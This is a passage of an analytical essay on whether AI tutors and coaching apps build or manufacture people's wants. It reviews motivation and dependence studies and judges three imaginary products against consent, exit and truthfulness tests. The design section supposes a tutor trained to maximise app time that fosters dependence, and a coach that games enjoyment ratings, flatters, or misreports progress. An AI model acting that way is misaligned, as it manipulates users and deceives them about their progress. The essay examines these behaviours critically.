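| Fractions, improved design | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

In the experiment in the top row, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the early problems. People who were weak at math could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers, so more of them may have remained in the AI group. The improved design used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The reading experiment did find a significant gap.

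How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the improved fractions experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to skip 13% of problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 7% for those who had worked alone. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't show that asking for answers made them skip more problems. But the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, which makes that explanation more plausible.

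*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments in which 3,562 people did work tasks. Fortune (2025) reports that after people had used AI for a task such as writing a Facebook post, their interest in working without it fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. That may be a sensible reaction to routine emails, since someone who learns that a machine can do a dull job has some reason to be bored when she has to do it herself. The same reaction would be a greater loss for a student who had signed up to learn to write.

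*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments that mostly tested knowledge. In one, with 211 students, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another experiment, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake).

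Some studies measure interest while students still have the tool. *Who Benefits, and When?* (Lee, 2026) followed 23 third-grade pupils who used an AI mathematics platform for a semester. Their interest in mathematics rose in the first month, but the increase didn't last to the end of the semester. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the platform caused either change, though novelty often has this effect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant difference in interest between marketing students who had an AI tutor and those who didn't. But *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation.

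Interviews suggest that using AI might reduce students' motivation by weakening their sense of accomplishment. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), 8 of 13 programming students who used AI said they felt less accomplished. One said it was "just because I didn't do it myself" and expected to "probably fail" without AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) similarly concludes that software engineering students who handed their judgement over to AI began to lose motivation, although every team in the course still delivered a working system.

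A better trial would copy the 1973 experiment with felt-tip pens, in which psychologists left the pens out and watched who chose to draw. Researchers could give half the classes an AI tutor for a term, take it away, and leave optional puzzles in every classroom a month later. If the pupils who had used the tutor picked up fewer puzzles than the others, the tutor would have reduced their interest, even if it had raised their marks.

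### Coaches for personality, health and mood

Coaching apps are more likely to try to change what people want or how they feel. In 2021 the psychologist Mirjam Stieger and her colleagues published a trial of PEACH, a smartphone coach for people who wanted to change their personalities. The app, which predated today's chatbots, coached each of the 1,523 participants for three months on a trait they had chosen to raise or lower, such as extraversion. Some had to wait a month before starting and served as a comparison group.

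People who wanted to increase a trait reported an increase of about half a standard deviation, and those who wanted to reduce one reported a similar decrease. Friends and relatives also noticed the increases, but the decreases they reported were not statistically significant. The changes lasted at least three months after the coaching ended. This is some of the best evidence that software can help people become more like who they want to be, and that the change can last after they stop using it. However, people who had worked on a trait for months, and the friends they had told about it, may have been inclined to see an improvement.

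In 2025 Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues reported a trial with 368 adults at risk of diabetes. They referred some to a programme with human coaches and others to an app that used AI to send personal prompts about diet and exercise. After a year, about 32% of each group had met the programme's goals for weight, exercise or blood sugar. The app seems to have changed people's behaviour about as well as human coaches did, but the goals didn't include enjoying the diet or exercise.

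Also in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Over four weeks, symptoms fell by about half among the depressed people who used it, and they improved more than similar people on a waiting list. That is an easy comparison, because people on a waiting list get no attention. The trial therefore can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist, who also has a duty to notice when treatment isn't working.

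A coach that helps may also become hard to give up. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or talked, but people chose how long to spend, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The result doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonely, but it is a good reason for developers to watch their heaviest users.

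### Three designs

Pietarinen and colleagues have proposed a "legitimacy audit" for AI in teaching, to assess whether a tool supports a pupil's own judgement or replaces it. They have a research plan but no results yet. The table instead applies the tests of consent, endorsement, truthfulness, exit and capability expansion to three imaginary products. The first is an algebra tutor that withdraws its help as a 14-year-old girl improves. The second teaches her the same algebra, but its developers have trained it to maximise the time she spends in the app. The third is a coach that a 40-year-old man hires because he hates running and would like to enjoy it.

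| Test | Tutor that withdraws help | Tutor that maximises time | Exercise coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The school needs a good reason and should listen to her | Fails: she agreed to learn algebra, not to stay longer than she needs | Passes for the goal, but he should also agree to the methods |
| Endorsement | She may object now and approve later | Her approval proves little | Passes if he is still glad after a break from the coach |
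| Truthfulness | Passes if it explains why it holds back | Fails if it hides that she could move on | Passes if it reports his progress honestly |
| Exit | Passes | Fails if she can't work without it | Passes if he can stop, or run without it |
| Capability expansion | Passes if she does better alone | Depends on how it fills the time | Passes unless he injures himself or neglects the rest of his life |
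| Verdict | Cultivation, if it works | Manufacture of wants | Cultivation, with regular checks |

A tutor can withdraw help by estimating the chance, *p*, that the girl can solve the next problem alone, and offering help on a share 1 − *p* of problems. When *p* is 0.2, she gets help with eight problems in ten, and when *p* reaches 0.9, she gets help with one in ten. However, she can keep getting hints by answering incorrectly on purpose. The rule may also withdraw help too soon, as the students who had to wait for their tutor might complain.

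Her present approval is a poor guide to whether this tutor treats her well. If she is like the pupils in Tennessee, she may stop using it just when it begins to make her think. Her school can't defend the tutor by saying she will be grateful one day, for the same reason that the piano pupil's parents couldn't. The school can tell her that people who work through problems tend to remember more, and let her ask for a full explanation when she is stuck. The method still works after she has heard the reason for it, so the tutor doesn't need to trick her. The school should also check whether she does better in tests taken without the tutor, because frustrating her is justified only if she does.

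A tutor that maximises time in the app could begin with the same lessons as one that withdraws help. Suppose the student could master fractions in ten hours with the tutor that withdraws help. If she instead spent two hours a week over a 40-week school year with a tutor that kept supplying answers, she would use it for 80 hours and might never master them. A developer who scores tutors by time in the app would score the second one eight times as high. Training on that score would favour whatever kept her coming back, such as easy problems with plenty of praise, or a cartoon teacher who looked sad when she left.

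The objection is to making time the goal, because that goal gives no reason to end a session once she has learned the material. The company could cite the students in Taiwan, who spent more time practising and also learned more, but their extra time came from working on problems the tutor had chosen to suit what they knew. Hayek denied that any producer could control people's wants, but software that tests one girl's reactions every evening comes closer to such control than a poster does.

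She may well love this tutor, and she can close the app whenever she likes, but that doesn't help her much if, like the programming student, she expects to fail without it. She could then leave the company only by accepting worse marks, whereas better teaching would have let her leave without them. If the company told her that it chooses problems to keep her using the app even after she has learned the topic, she might still enjoy them, as people enjoy video games that work this way. But she would know she was playing a game, and her school would have good reason to find another tutor.

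The man who hires a running coach has a second-order desire to enjoy running, so he starts with better consent than either version of the girl. But this doesn't mean he agrees to every way of making him enjoy it. The coach might shame him by sending his times to his colleagues, or tell him he is improving when he isn't. The man should know about such methods beforehand and be able to refuse them, and false reports would be wrong even if they worked.

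His coach is harder to judge than a maths tutor, because he can't prove in an exam that he enjoys running. If the developers reward the software for the enjoyment he reports, it may learn to raise his ratings without making running any more pleasant, for example by asking him only after short, sunny runs. A better test would be whether he keeps running for a month without messages from the coach. If he does, he has probably acquired a taste for running, or at least a habit. If he stops, he may have been running for the coach's praise. Rewards can also weaken an interest that someone already has, so the coach should offer fewer of them once he begins to enjoy running.

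He may then want to keep the coach anyway, as some people keep a personal trainer for years because they like the company. That needn't be a failure. The coach would treat him badly if it made going without it unpleasant to keep his subscription, or let him believe he couldn't run without it when he could.

### Anthropic's constitution and the European ban

Some developers have written rules about this kind of dependence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which is used to train its Claude models, tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve a person's real interests. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can simply supply code to someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but that is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. Claude may also give emotional support to a person who relies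 on it, while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. The constitution says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friend does them good and not out of compulsion.

This rule would forbid the tutor that maximises time and allow the one that withdraws help. But it relies on the test of reflective endorsement, so it has the same weakness. A man who has come to prefer a chatbot to his friends may endorse that preference after long reflection, partly because of what the chatbot has said to him. The advice about other sources of support helps, since it protects the friendships that might lead him to reconsider. Long trials would also be needed to show how a model behaves in the sixth month of someone's daily conversations with it, because a written rule isn't evidence of that.

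The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if nobody intended these effects. A separate clause bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

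Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent the harm chatbots can do in long relationships. For example, a therapy chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months, through conversations that each seem trivial. Krook also thinks that telling people they are talking to a machine does too little good, because they can become attached to it anyway, and there is some evidence that such labels make them trust it more.

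His doubts apply to the algebra tutor too. A company that kept a 14-year-old girl in its app for 70 unnecessary hours would have used up her evenings and perhaps reduced her interest in mathematics. A regulator would have to show that this was significant harm, and that manipulation or her age explained why she stayed. The exercise coach would probably be legal even if it flattered the man into paying for another year, unless the flattery led to more serious harm, such as from running on an injured knee.
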